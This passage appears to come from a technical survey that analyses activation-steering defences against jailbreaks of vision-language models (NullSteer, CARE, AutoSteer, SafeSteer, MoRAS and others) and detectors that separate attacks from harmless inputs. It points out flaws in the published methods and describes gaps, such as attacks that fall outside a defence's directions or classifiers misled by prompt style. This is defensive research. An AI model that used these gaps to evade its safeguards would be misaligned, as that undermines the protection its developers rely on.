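A defender could try to close these gaps by collecting more benign activations, but a larger sample leaves fewer directions for steering. Once the sample contains as many linearly independent activations as there are dimensions, it spans the whole space. The exact null space then contains only the zero vector, so P is zero and the defence never steers.

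NullSteer avoids this by relaxing the definition. It finds the eigenvectors of H_b H_bᵀ, which are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the sampled activations along that direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that H_b H_bᵀ has the same null space as the sample, and that proof is also correct. But they then treat directions with "zero or near-zero" eigenvalues alike. For the near-zero ones, P H_b = 0 holds only approximately, so the two-line proof no longer gives exactly zero.

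The total error over the sampled activations, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of P h, equals the sum of the eigenvalues that the defender rounded down to zero.

If the defender in the example adds the near miss (4, 1, 0.2) to the benign sample, the three activations span the whole space, with eigenvalues of about 43.6, 2.4 and 0.024. This leaves no direction in which to steer unless the smallest eigenvalue is treated as zero. With Δ̃ refitted and λ = 1, the added activation receives about 6% of the vector meant for the malicious input, down from 10%. The other two, which previously received nothing, now receive about −4% and −3%, which are pushes in the opposite direction. The error has spread to the whole sample, and each of these percentages would be five times as large at λ = 5.

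In their implementation details, Zhu and colleagues give neither a cut-off for "near-zero" nor the number of directions kept. These choices matter because a looser cut-off leaves more directions open for steering but also lets more of each benign activation through.

### What a sample of eight would mean

Zhu and colleagues report that performance on ordinary visual questions stops improving at around N_b = 8. The caption of their graph defines N_b as the number of benign activations, and the accompanying discussion refers to benign samples without mentioning hundreds or thousands. Taken literally, this means about eight activations are enough to reach the best performance on these questions.

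Eight activations span at most eight dimensions. Activations in the 13-billion-parameter models have 5,120 dimensions, so the exact guarantee would cover less than 0.2% of directions, although these would include most of the shared component. Benchmarks such as MM-Vet include questions about charts, street signs and arithmetic as well as ordinary photographs, and the resulting activations are unlikely to all lie in the span of eight examples.

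The face-value reading also conflicts with the reason for using H_b H_bᵀ. Zhu and colleagues justify this d × d matrix, where d is the number of dimensions, as a smaller substitute for H_b when N_b is much larger than d. With eight samples, it is far bigger than H_b. The justification makes sense if the graph counts thousands of activations, but 8,000 samples would normally span all 5,120 dimensions. The exact null space would then be empty, and the whole defence would depend on the cut-off. The guarantee would be only approximate, though broader than the exact one that eight samples give.

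A small benign sample might be enough in practice for a reason that has little to do with the guarantee. Rearranging the formula for Δ̃ shows that the correction is always a weighted sum of the targets used in the fit. The weights depend only on how strongly the new activation overlaps with the malicious training activations, after P has removed whatever those share with the benign sample. Zhu and colleagues use 96 malicious samples, so the correction can respond to at most 96 directions. A harmless activation far outside the protected span still receives no steering if it has no component along any of those directions.

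Unfamiliar attacks can escape steering in the same way. If the example had a fourth axis, on which neither the benign sample nor the malicious activation had any component, an attack that differed from ordinary inputs only along that axis would lie outside the span. The guarantee would not cover it, but the fitted map would still add nothing to it. NullSteer steers inputs that resemble its training attacks in ways that its benign sample does not, so a wider benign sample cannot help against an attack that resembles neither the training attacks nor the benign sample.

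### Errors in the fit to refusal

The other half of NullSteer decides what to add to a malicious activation. The defender places the malicious activations in a matrix H_m, and chooses Δ̃ to minimise

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖² + β‖Δ̃PH_m − V‖²

Here α and β are weights in the fit, and this α is unrelated to ASTRA's steering strength. The term with R pulls the correction towards a refusal target, and the term with α keeps the map small. The columns of V are harmful directions, which Zhu and colleagues find by masking image tokens in nearly the same way as ASTRA does.

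The term with V is meant to suppress these harmful directions. As printed, it does the opposite. A squared distance is smallest when its two parts are equal, so minimising ‖Δ̃PH_m − V‖² pulls the correction towards V, and the update rule then adds that correction to the activation. Ignoring the penalty on large maps, the best correction for a malicious activation is

(r + βv) / (1 + β)

where r and v are the matching columns of R and V. This is a weighted average of the refusal target and the harmful direction. To push against V, the term would need a plus sign in place of its minus.

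The closed-form solution contains a separate mistake. Write X for PH_m. Setting the derivative of the stated loss to zero gives

Δ̃ = (R + βV) Xᵀ ((1 + β) XXᵀ + αP)⁺

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also works for matrices with no ordinary inverse. Zhu and colleagues print

Δ̃ = (R + βV) Xᵀ (XXᵀ + (α + β) P)⁺

The difference arises in the appendix's derivation, which merges the terms with R and V into a single squared distance to R + βV and moves the leftover β into the penalty on the size of the map. Expanding the squares shows that this β should multiply XXᵀ instead. The two formulas agree if β = 0, but not in general.

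A one-dimensional example shows both problems. Let X = 2, R = 4, V = −2 and α = β = 1, so that refusal and harm point in opposite directions. Without the harmful-direction term, the fitted correction is 3.2, close to the target of 4. With the term as printed, the loss reaches its minimum of 18.22 at a correction of 0.89. The published formula does not minimise the loss, because it gives a correction of 1.33, where the loss is 18.67. Reversing the sign in front of V, as the stated purpose requires, would raise the correction to 2.67.

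Zhu and colleagues nonetheless report that the defence works better with the harmful-direction term. Their code may use the intended sign, or the weight β may be small. V may also have some useful content, since it comes from real differences between activations rather than from opposite numbers on a line. The paper doesn't link to any code that could settle this. Neither mistake affects the proof about benign activations, which holds for any Δ̃, but both weaken the claim that the mathematics explains how the method suppresses attacks.

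A smaller question is why the fit uses the columns of R, the refusal target, as corrections to add when they are described as the model's hidden states during a safe refusal. A perfect fit would therefore move a malicious activation from h to h + λr, but reaching r would require a correction of r − h.

This may do little harm. Because the next layers rescale each activation, h + λr has much the same effect as a weighted average of h and the refusal state r, with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on r. At λ = 5, which Zhu and colleagues found gave the best balance between safety and usefulness, that weight is five-sixths. The defence therefore comes close to replacing the activation, much as ASTRA does with its large values of α.

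### Harm as a ratio of variances

CARE finds directions in which activations vary more under attack than they do for ordinary inputs, and removes them. It has no protected subspace or refusal target. Fu and colleagues apply it to Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, two newer open models. Each layer in these models has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. CARE edits the output of the feed-forward modules in a few middle layers, chosen because blocking them changed the attack success rate most.

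The attack data are broader than those of ASTRA or NullSteer. They include images from the JailBreakV benchmark (which Fu and colleagues excluded from the later evaluation), adversarial samples, and *FigStep* images with the request written as text. All of them had produced harmful answers. The benign data are photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

CARE first selects the tokens that seem to matter most. For each visual token i and text token j it computes a similarity from the squared distance D_ij between their activations:

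K_ij = exp(−D_ij / median of D)

CARE then subtracts each visual token's average similarity to the text from its similarity to each text token, and sums the squared differences. A visual token that is equally close to every text token scores zero, and one that is close to some and far from others scores high. Text tokens get a similar score from their distances to each other. CARE keeps the highest-scoring eighth of the tokens.

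CARE's scoring takes much less compute than ASTRA's random masking because it doesn't rerun the model with tokens hidden. It also gives weaker evidence, since ASTRA measures whether hiding a token makes compliance less likely, whereas a high score in CARE shows only that a token's activation is unevenly related to the text. The supplement wrongly claims that the visual scores stay the same if all the text activations shift by a constant amount. Shifting the text activations but not the image activations changes the distances between them, so the scores depend partly on the modality gap, which need not be related to the attack.

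From the selected tokens CARE computes two covariance matrices, C_m for malicious and C_b for benign activations. A covariance matrix records how much a set of vectors varies in each direction around its average. CARE then solves the generalised eigenproblem

C_m u = λ C_b u

For each solution u, the number λ (not NullSteer's steering strength) is the variance of malicious inputs along u divided by that of benign inputs. If λ is 5, malicious inputs have five times the variance of benign ones in that direction. Fu and colleagues prove that the solution with the largest λ maximises this ratio, which is a correct and standard result. They keep the 256 solutions with the largest λ and run the procedure separately for image and text tokens.

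The calculation requires C_b to be invertible, so it needs either more benign activations than dimensions or some regularisation. The published steps don't mention regularisation. Directions in which the benign sample barely varies also produce very large ratios, even if the attacks barely vary there either.

A more basic limitation is that CARE centres the malicious and benign activations separately, subtracting each group's own average. This discards the difference between the two averages, which is what an ordinary steering vector consists of. Suppose the benign activations along some direction are −1 and 1, and the malicious ones are 9 and 11. The direction separates the groups perfectly, but both groups have a variance of 1, so the ratio is 1 and CARE's criterion does not favour the direction. An attack that moved every activation by the same amount would not affect the eigenproblem.

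### Why CARE's projector may not project

After finding its harmful directions, CARE places them in a matrix U and applies

h′ = P_safe h + β (I − P_safe) h_benign, with P_safe = I − UUᵀ

The second term replaces the component that the first term deletes with a benign activation's component in the same directions. This design is sensible because, if U is orthonormal, β = 1 and h_benign is the benign average, the formula subtracts that average from h, deletes the difference's component in the harmful directions, and adds the average back. The benign average is then the projection's reference point, as the calibration activation is for ASTRA's gate.

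A projection needs U to be orthonormal (UᵀU = I), but this does not generally hold. To solve the eigenproblem, CARE rescales the space so that benign activations vary equally in all directions, finds orthonormal eigenvectors W there, and converts them back with U = C_b^(−1/2) W. This conversion can change the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The resulting U satisfies UᵀC_bU = I, the normalisation that Fu and colleagues use in their supplement.

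The printed operator's effect depends on the scale of the activations, so changing the units in which they are measured would change how the defence behaves. For a single harmful direction that lies along one of the natural axes of the benign data, the operator leaves 75% of the harmful component in place if the benign variance along that axis is 4, and removes the component exactly if the variance is 1. If the variance is 0.25, the operator multiplies the component by −3, which reverses it and triples its size.

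A defender can easily fix this by replacing UUᵀ with U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ, or by converting U to an orthonormal basis of the same subspace before using it. Neither the main text nor the supplement includes such a step, so the published construction is faulty. The code in the repository Fu and colleagues point to may well include the step, since an operator that reversed and enlarged many components would probably ruin ordinary answers, and they report mostly modest losses.

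The supplement also states a bound on how much harmful variation can remain:

‖h′ − μ_b‖² ≤ (1 − λ_k) ‖h − μ_b‖²

Here μ_b is the benign average, λ_k is the smallest variance ratio among the directions kept, and both lengths are weighted by the malicious covariance. The left side can't be negative. If every direction kept has a ratio above 1, as one would hope for directions that CARE labels harmful, then 1 − λ_k is negative, which makes the right side negative unless the length there is zero. With a ratio of 5, for example, the bound would require a squared length to be at most −4 times another squared length. The bound therefore fails in the very case Fu and colleagues designed the method for, and gives no assurance about attacks.

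A "projection strength" of 4.5 adds to the uncertainty because the supplement does not say which symbol it refers to. A true projection has no adjustable strength. If the number is β, CARE replaces the harmful component with 4.5 times the benign one. If it multiplies UUᵀ, and U is orthonormal, the operator turns a harmful component of 1 into −3.5, the same kind of overshoot that ASTRA produces.

CARE's last step blends two versions of the activation, one corrected with the image subspace and the other with the text subspace. According to the supplement's proof, each version's weight is proportional to the length of its correction, so if the image correction is three times as long as the text correction, it gets 75% of the weight. (The formula in the main text has a different vector in the numerator, apparently a misprint.) Proportional weighting is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the supplement's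 theorem does not support the claim that it is optimal. The objective being minimised is linear in the weight, so its minimum would give all the weight to whichever correction is smaller.

The blend makes the correction depend on the input, but CARE has no gate to exempt harmless inputs, so it edits every activation at the chosen layers. A high variance ratio doesn't mean that benign inputs vary little along the deleted directions. For example, if attacks have a variance of 50 along a direction and benign inputs have 10, deleting that direction would remove a good deal of ordinary information.

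With an orthonormal basis and β = 1, the average squared change that one subspace makes to a benign activation equals the total benign variance along the deleted directions. A defender could calculate this from the benign sample before deployment, but the result would hold only for inputs like those in the sample. When Fu and colleagues added 500 photographs from Flickr to the COCO set, scores rose on all three general benchmarks they used, which suggests that COCO alone had left out some variation that the model needs.

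## Steering set by a classifier, a risk score or a learned vector

ASTRA uses one vector to set both the strength and the direction of steering. Several defences from 2025 separate the two. One component estimates the risk of an input, and the steering direction comes from elsewhere, usually from how the model responds to text. The defender then needs no adversarial images to find the direction, but any information about image attacks has to come from the component that estimates risk.

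### AutoSteer: a probe with a threshold

The simplest gate switches steering on or off. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, built one for LLaVA-OneVision and for Chameleon, a model that converts images and text into one shared set of tokens. Their method, AutoSteer, uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability that the input is toxic from the activation at one layer. They trained the probe, which has a single hidden layer of 64 units, on 3,000 toxic and 3,000 safe examples.

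To choose the layer, Wu and colleagues take pairs of inputs that differ in toxicity but use similar language, and subtract the safe activation from the toxic one. They average the cosines between all these differences. A high average means toxicity shifts the activation in a consistent direction. The best layers were 20 for LLaVA-OneVision and 24 for Chameleon. Because a cosine doesn't depend on length, a layer can score well even when the shift is tiny, as long as it is consistent.

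If the probe returns 0.5 or more, AutoSteer applies its correction to every token of the answer. Otherwise it does nothing. The correction changes the model's output embeddings, which are the vectors that the model compares with its final activation to score each possible next word:

e′ = (I + εW) e

Here e is the embedding of one word, ε is 0.1, and W is a square matrix trained on 3,000 toxic examples to make the model give a standard refusal. (For LLaVA-OneVision, the training also included 3,000 toxic images.) Editing the vocabulary may seem different from steering activations, but the two are equivalent here. A word's score is the dot product of the final activation h and the word's embedding, and

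h · (I + εW) e = (h + εWᵀh) · e

Changing all the embeddings has the same effect as adding εWᵀh to the final activation h. AutoSteer therefore steers at the end of the network, using the matrix W to compute a new direction for each token.

A switch treats scores of 0.6 and 0.99 the same. This matters little in practice, because Wu and colleagues report that the probe's scores cluster near 0 and 1. They also found that weak steering can be worse than none, which is a reason to avoid intermediate strengths, though the evidence here is a single prompt. They varied ε for a request about stealing skis, which the unsteered model answered unsafely. At ε = 0.03 the answer became more detailed, at 0.06 it drifted off the topic, at 0.07 it was unsafe again, and at 0.08 the model refused.

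### SafeSteer: a classifier that can reverse the push

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSteer*, let the strength vary continuously, and they let it go below zero. (The method has no connection with the decoding-level defence that Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, published under the same name.)

The direction comes from a safety prefix, a short piece of text that begins "As an AI assistant". For each input, SafeSteer measures the activation a at one layer with and without the prefix:

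v_raw = a(image, text + prefix) − a(image, text)

The same image appears on both sides, so the difference shows the effect of the added prefix. The image can still influence the result, because the prefix may shift the activation differently when the model is processing an attack.

Zeng and colleagues consider raw vectors too noisy to use directly. Before deployment, they collect raw vectors from malicious and benign inputs, stack them in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the raw vectors they account for. The top five span what the paper calls the safety subspace. It holds safe directions, meaning those in which a safety instruction tends to move the activation. SafeSteer projects the steering vector onto this subspace, not the activation, so it doesn't delete anything from the activation as VLM-GUARD and CARE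 do. It amplifies the part of the raw vector inside the subspace and damps the rest:

v_final = γ_amp v_inside + γ_sup v_outside, with γ_amp > 1 and 0 ≤ γ_sup < 1

The paper presents this as an alternative to averaging many differences into one vector. The two approaches may differ less than that suggests, because the published procedure does not subtract the mean before the decomposition. If the raw vectors share a large common shift, the top-ranked direction will lie close to their average. Amplification cannot increase the size of the steering update, because the update rule later divides v_final by its length, so only the ratio of γ_sup to γ_amp has any effect.

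The gate is a small neural network that takes the activations of the prompt's last token in the last few layers and returns p, the probability that the input is malicious. Zeng and colleagues trained it on part of the JailBreakV benchmark, although they describe the whole framework as training-free. The probability sets the strength:

α = α_init (2p − 1)

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v_final/‖v_final‖

For LLaVA-1.5, SafeSteer sets α_init to 1 and steers the first 30 tokens of the answer at a middle layer. If α is positive, it also attaches the safety prefix to the model's response.

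A two-dimensional example shows that the push can be positive or negative. Suppose the subspace is the first axis and the raw vector is (2, 6). With γ_amp = 2 and γ_sup = 0.5, the refined vector is (4, 3). It lies mostly inside the subspace, whereas the raw vector lies mostly outside it. The activation is (−6, 8), which has length 10 and is perpendicular to the refined vector.

| | Input judged harmful | Input judged harmless |
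|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Strength α | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Length of the push | 8 | 6 |
| New activation | (0.4, 12.8) | (−10.8, 4.4) |
| Change of direction | 39° towards safety | 31° away from safety |
| Safety prefix | On | Off |

Only an input with p = 0.5 receives no push. The more confidently the classifier labels an input harmless, the harder SafeSteer pushes its activation, and at p = 0 the push is as long as the activation. Input-conditioned steering usually aims for the opposite. Zeng and colleagues do this deliberately, to make answers to ordinary questions more informative by moving the activation away from the effect of a safety instruction.

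SafeSteer depends more than AutoSteer on an accurate classifier. If AutoSteer's probe gives an attack a score of 0.2, the model is as vulnerable as it was without the defence. If SafeSteer's classifier gives the same score, SafeSteer pushes the activation away from safety, and the model may comply more readily than it would with no defence.

Normalising the vector can also amplify noise. If an attack image leaves the prefix with little effect on the model, the raw vector will be short and may be mostly noise, but SafeSteer still scales it to the same length as any other.

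### Does SafeSteer need a second pass?

Zeng and colleagues say that the defence runs in a single inference pass, but the raw vector requires activations from two versions of the prompt. The amount of extra computation depends on where the prefix goes. Their formula places it after the user's text, and they describe it as a prefix to the model's response. With the prefix there, the model can process the image and question once, store the intermediate results (as these models normally do while generating text), and then process only the prefix's few tokens. If the prefix comes before the question, the model has to process at least the question twice.

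In either case SafeSteer generates only one full answer. This is probably what "single pass" means, since the paper contrasts it with defences that generate an answer, check it and then generate another.

The measured times are consistent with a modest amount of extra computation. On ordinary questions from MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5 took 1.71 seconds per response without a defence and 2.05 seconds with SafeSteer, an increase of 20%. On harmful requests, the time fell from 4.26 to 2.42 seconds, presumably because a refusal is shorter than a set of instructions.

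### MoRAS: a risk score from the first words

Both AutoSteer and SafeSteer need a trained classifier. Park and colleagues instead have the VLM begin an answer under a strict safety instruction, and measure how much that beginning resembles a refusal. Their method, MoRAS, handles each query in four steps:

1. The VLM writes one sentence describing anything in the image that matters for safety, including any printed text.
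2. MoRAS puts this sentence and an instruction to refuse unsafe requests in front of the user's question, and the model generates three tokens.
3. MoRAS compares the word probabilities at those three positions with the ones typical of refusals, which gives a similarity S between 0 and 1.
4. It discards the three tokens, returns to the original question and steers the first three tokens of the real answer according to S.

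The safety instruction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so MoRAS uses it only to measure risk. Park and colleagues attribute many jailbreaks to the model's failure to attend to the dangerous part of the image, and the description is meant to draw its attention there. The description suits structured attacks because it should include any request printed in the image. It may be less reliable against perturbation attacks, because the image is optimised to mislead the same model that writes the description.

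For the comparison in step 3, Park and colleagues ran 50 harmful written requests and averaged the last-layer activations at each of the first three positions of the answers. They call these averages "unsafe prototypes", but what they represent is the start of a refusal. MoRAS converts them into word probabilities and weights the three positions by 1, 0.3 and 0.09, so the first token matters most. A sigmoid then turns the similarity into a risk score:

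r = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(S − S_b)))

The midpoint S_b is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples, and k is set so that the risk r is about 0.99 when the similarity S is 1. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, S_b is 0.712 and k is 15.955. With these values, a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03, and a similarity of 0.9 gives a risk of 0.95.

Because the first token dominates, a harmless answer can get a high risk score if it starts with the same token as a refusal. Suppose typical refusals start with the three tokens that spell "I'm", and the model is certain to begin its answer to a harmless question with "I think the". Only the first token matches, but the similarity is still 1/(1 + 0.3² + 0.09²) = 0.91, and the risk score is 0.96. Answers to questions about pictures more often begin with "The" or "Yes", so the problem may be rare in practice.

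The steering step moves the last-layer activation h towards the refusal average μ for the same position:

h′ = h + r(μ − h) = (1 − r)h + rμ

This is a weighted average, so the activation can't go past μ however high the risk is, whereas ASTRA's push can be many times larger than the harmful component. The weighted average also has no separate strength for the defender to tune.

MoRAS steers at the last layer, so it can influence the rest of the answer only through the three tokens it helps to choose. No later layer processes the changed activation, and when the model generates further tokens it draws on the earlier layers, which MoRAS does not change. At a high risk score, MoRAS in effect writes "I'm" and relies on the undefended model to continue with "sorry".

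The word scores at this point are a linear function of the activation, so steering also averages the scores for the original answer with those for a refusal. As r rises, the preferred opening should switch fairly suddenly from the original answer to a refusal. Tests with the same r for every input fit this account. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 complied with 59.3% of *FigStep* requests when undefended, 56.4% at r = 0.25 and 0.6% at r = 0.5.

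The same tests show why MoRAS needs its gate, which uses the risk score to set r. Fixed steering lowered the model's MM-Vet score from 30.5 with no defence to 23.9 at r = 0.5 and 6.2 at r = 0.75. With the gate, the score stayed at 30.5.

### L2S: a predicted vector for each input

In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) vary the steering direction more than its strength. They argue that the right kind of safe answer depends on the request. For example, a model should refuse to help with hacking but answer a question about symptoms with advice to see a doctor.

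For each training input, they append two alternative completions to the prompt, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that shows the undesired behaviour. Subtracting the activations at the last token gives a vector for that input. A defender can't do this after deployment without already knowing what sort of request has arrived. The method, L2S, therefore trains a small two-layer network g to predict the vector from the activation of the query's last token, and adds the prediction to each generated token:

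h′ = h + α g(x)

The network takes its input from layer 30 and steers at layer 15. It can use a later layer to steer an earlier one because the model finishes processing the query before it starts to write. Training takes 10 to 20 seconds once the activations are available.

L2S has no mechanism for limiting steering to harmful inputs. In the safety experiments, the steering strength α is 2.2 for every input. All the training examples come from *MM-SafetyBench*, and the target is always a more cautious answer, so the network is not trained to return a vector near zero for a harmless image such as a holiday photograph.

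Parekh and colleagues trained L2S on 80% of 1,531 benchmark queries and tested it on the rest, about 306. L2S reduced the average share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe from 27.6% to 8.2%. A fixed vector, built only from the completions for harmful activities, reduced it to 8.9%, a difference of about two answers. L2S had a clearer advantage on legal, financial and health questions, where it raised the share of answers that recommended an expert from 25.0% to 39.5%, while the fixed vector raised it to 27.6%. So compared with the fixed vector, L2S mostly improved the type of safe answer and did little to reduce harm further. Its failures include an answer that was safe but unrelated to the query, and one that mixed a warning with harmful instructions.

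### SPO-VLM: a vector refined by reinforcement learning

*Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPO-VLM, which focuses on improving a single steering vector. The method computes a difference of means from each of three datasets of toxic or harmful text and adds the three together with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. It then refines the sum with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that developers often use to train language models on human preferences. PPO normally changes the model's weights, but here it changes only the steering vector. The training data pair a preferred answer with an undesired one, and the reward has one term for low toxicity and another for agreement between the image and its caption.

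The published formulas do not quite match this description. The agreement term is the negative cosine similarity between the image's and the caption's representations, so it is highest when the two disagree. PPO limits each update by keeping a ratio close to 1, its value when nothing has changed. SPO-VLM replaces that ratio with the difference between two ratios, which is 0 when the vector has no effect, but keeps the limits around 1. The code may differ from the formulas on both points.

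The paper calls the steering adaptive, but the three weights are constants and the formulas add the same vector to every input. The method as printed is therefore fixed steering with a better-trained vector. However, the layers and strengths in the experiments match those used for ASTRA, so the implementation may reuse ASTRA's cosine gate.

On Qwen2-VL, the refinement lowered average toxicity from 21.0% to 11.5%. The toxicity reward and the toxicity test both use Detoxify, so some of that drop may come from optimising for the same classifier used in the test. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the attack success rate fell from 11.0% to 6.4%, with compliance scored by a different classifier.

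### What the designs require

The table compares the five methods with ASTRA.

| Defence | Source of direction | Gate | Training and preparation | Added computation per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | Adversarial images | Cosine with the harmful direction, with no push below zero | No trained network, but PGD on 16 images for each attack setting | A short calculation for each generated token |
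| AutoSteer | Matrix fitted to a standard refusal | On or off, at a probe score of 0.5 | Probe and refusal matrix | One run of the probe, plus the matrix at every token if the gate opens |
| SafeSteer | Effect of a safety prefix on the current input | Classifier, with strength from −1 to 1 | Classifier and five-dimensional subspace | Activations for a second version of the prompt, then an addition for 30 tokens |
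| MoRAS | Average start of a refusal to 50 written requests | Sigmoid of similarity to a refusal, from 0 to 1 | No trained network, 100 calibration examples | Two extra prompts and about 29 extra tokens |
| L2S | Pairs of contrasting completions | None for harm, but the vector varies with the input | Small network that predicts the vector | One run of the network, then an addition for each token |
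| SPO-VLM | Three text datasets, then PPO | None in the published formulas | Reinforcement learning on the vector | An addition for each token |

Park and colleagues timed the preparation of three of these defences on the same machine, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. ASTRA took 472 minutes, including 469 to make adversarial images. AutoSteer took 36 minutes, including 25 to test the probe, though the listed steps do not include training the refusal matrix. MoRAS took less than a minute and a half.

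Once deployed, ASTRA generated text the fastest of the inference-time defences in the reported comparison, while MoRAS has to process the image in three separate prompts. MoRAS generates 29 extra tokens, about a fifth of the 148 tokens that the undefended models' answers averaged in the reported measurements. For a question with a one-word answer, the model would generate far more text for the defence than for the answer.

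## Measurements of whether harmful and harmless image inputs separate

Every gate depends on attacks and ordinary inputs producing different activations. Several groups have tested whether they do, without steering the model, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, activations for pictures of safe and dangerous objects barely separate, while in others, those for harmful and harmless inputs separate almost perfectly.

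### One question, two kinds of picture

Park and colleagues, who designed MoRAS, made the most tightly controlled comparison. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" about 100 pictures of safe objects, such as chairs and clothing, and 100 pictures of dangerous ones, such as firearms and explosives. The question never changes, so any difference in the activations must come from the pictures. At each layer they took the activation of the prompt's last token and computed a Fisher ratio:

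F = (μ_s − μ_u)ᵀ (Σ_s + Σ_u + cI)⁻¹ (μ_s − μ_u)

Here μ_s and μ_u are the average activations for safe and unsafe inputs, Σ_s and Σ_u are the covariance matrices, and c is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. In one dimension, ignoring c, the ratio is the squared difference between the averages divided by the sum of the two variances. A high value means the groups are far apart relative to the spread within each.

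The ratio stayed low across the layers. Adding a one-sentence description of the image raised it. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests did not raise it alone, but raised it further when combined with the description. When Park and colleagues kept the description but removed the image, the ratio fell, so the description leaves out some of the image's useful information.

They repeated the test with printed text. For each *FigStep* image, they made a harmless counterpart by replacing the harmful request with instructions for something like pizza dough, and kept the typed question the same. Separation was again low, and the safety instruction and the description had the same effects as before. Comparing images of household objects with images of knives and guns gave the same pattern.

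The model writes this description itself, so it can identify the danger in the image, but little of that information reaches the last token of the original prompt. However, adding the description also means that the two groups no longer share the same text, since one prompt mentions a rifle and the other a chair, and this may explain part of the improvement.

It is hard to judge whether the ratio is low in absolute terms, because its size depends on c, a constant chosen for convenience. With only 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the two averages will almost always differ along some direction in which neither sample varies, and only c keeps the ratio finite there. Comparing the ratio between prompts is more informative. The safe and dangerous pictures came from different collections, which may differ in background or lighting, but such differences would make the groups easier to separate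 and so can't explain the low result.

### Attack sets against ordinary benchmarks

Fu and colleagues compared LLaVA-OneVision's activations on 500 samples from the JailBreakV benchmark with those on 500 ordinary questions from MM-Vet. They reduced the dimensions of the activations at each layer and measured how well the two groups separated, using the silhouette coefficient, a class-separation score and the Mahalanobis distance. The silhouette coefficient compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, and the Mahalanobis distance measures the gap between the groups relative to their spread. All three measures rose from about layer 16, peaked at layer 17 and then declined.

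The usual form of the Mahalanobis distance is nearly the same measure as the Fisher ratio. If both groups have the same covariance, the squared distance is twice the ratio (leaving out c). The choice of statistic is therefore unlikely to explain why CARE's data show a clear boundary and MoRAS's do not.

Zeng and colleagues measured the AUROC of the classifier that controls SafeSteer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.997 on LLaVA-1.5, 0.999 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.995 on Qwen2.5-VL. The attacks were 300 JailBreakV samples left out of its training and a second set covering eight types of attack. The harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet.

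The classifier also worked inside the defence. Adding SafeSteer's safety prefix to every input cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 62.8% to 21.2%, but it also cut the MM-Vet score from 28.1 to 9.2. When only the inputs that the classifier flagged got the prefix, the attack success rate was still 21.2% and the MM-Vet score was 27.8. This is good evidence that the classifier can distinguish these attacks from MM-Vet questions, but MM-Vet is again the only harmless set.

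*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of harmless set matters. Its detector, LoD, is trained without any attack examples. LoD trains a linear classifier at each layer on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with generated pictures, so every input gets a list of harm probabilities, one per layer. A small network then learns to compress and reconstruct the lists that harmless inputs produce, and a large reconstruction error counts as a sign of attack.

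LoD was tested on five kinds of attack, with harmless questions taken first from SEED-Bench and then from MM-Vet2, an extended version of MM-Vet. The same tests were run on HiddenDetect, a detector by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that looks for refusal-related signals in the activations. The table gives the average AUROC over the five attacks.

| Model | LoD, SEED-Bench | LoD, MM-Vet2 | HiddenDetect, SEED-Bench | HiddenDetect, MM-Vet2 |
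|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.9999 | 0.980 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.982 | 0.676 | 0.816 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.820 |

The attacks are identical in each pair of columns. For LoD on LLaVA-1.6, changing the harmless questions raises the chance of rating a harmless question as more suspicious than an attack from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. HiddenDetect gets worse on two models and better on the third. Its averages also combine very different results for different attacks. On SEED-Bench, its AUROC ranges from 0.34 to 0.998. A value below 0.5 means that it tends to rate the attacks as less suspicious than the harmless questions.

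LoD raises an alarm when an input's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, which Liang and colleagues set using a third harmless dataset. For LLaVA-1.6, the threshold was 0.075, and the average error was 0.107 on MM-Vet2 and 0.0095 on SEED-Bench. The MM-Vet2 average also exceeded the threshold on the other two models, so LoD would probably raise many false alarms on harmless questions like those in MM-Vet2.

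### How both results can be true

An attack set and an ordinary benchmark differ in topic, wording and picture style as well as in harmfulness, and a classifier can use any of these differences to tell the two apart. MoRAS's test removes most of the differences.

Differences in prompt style can greatly inflate the measured separation. Suppose activations vary along two independent directions, one for the style of the prompt and one for the danger of what the picture shows. The attack set and the benchmark each have a standard deviation of 2 along both directions, and their means differ by 7 in style and 1 in danger. The Fisher ratio is (49 + 1)/8 = 6.25, and if both groups are normally distributed, the best linear gate has an AUROC of 0.994. If style is held constant, only the difference in danger remains. The ratio falls to 0.125, and even a gate refitted to the new data reaches an AUROC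 of only 0.64. The original gate would do no better, because it gives style seven times as much weight as danger.

This shows that a classifier can reach an AUROC of 0.995 against MM-Vet and still be very poor at distinguishing a harmful picture from a harmless one that comes with the same question. It doesn't prove that SafeSteer's classifier relies on style. LoD's layer results are open to a similar doubt. Its linear classifiers exceed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, which Liang and colleagues attribute to visual information making harm recognisable earlier than in text models. But the harmless training requests came from a visual question-answering dataset and the harmful ones from AdvBench, so the classifiers could probably separate them by wording alone, even at early layers.

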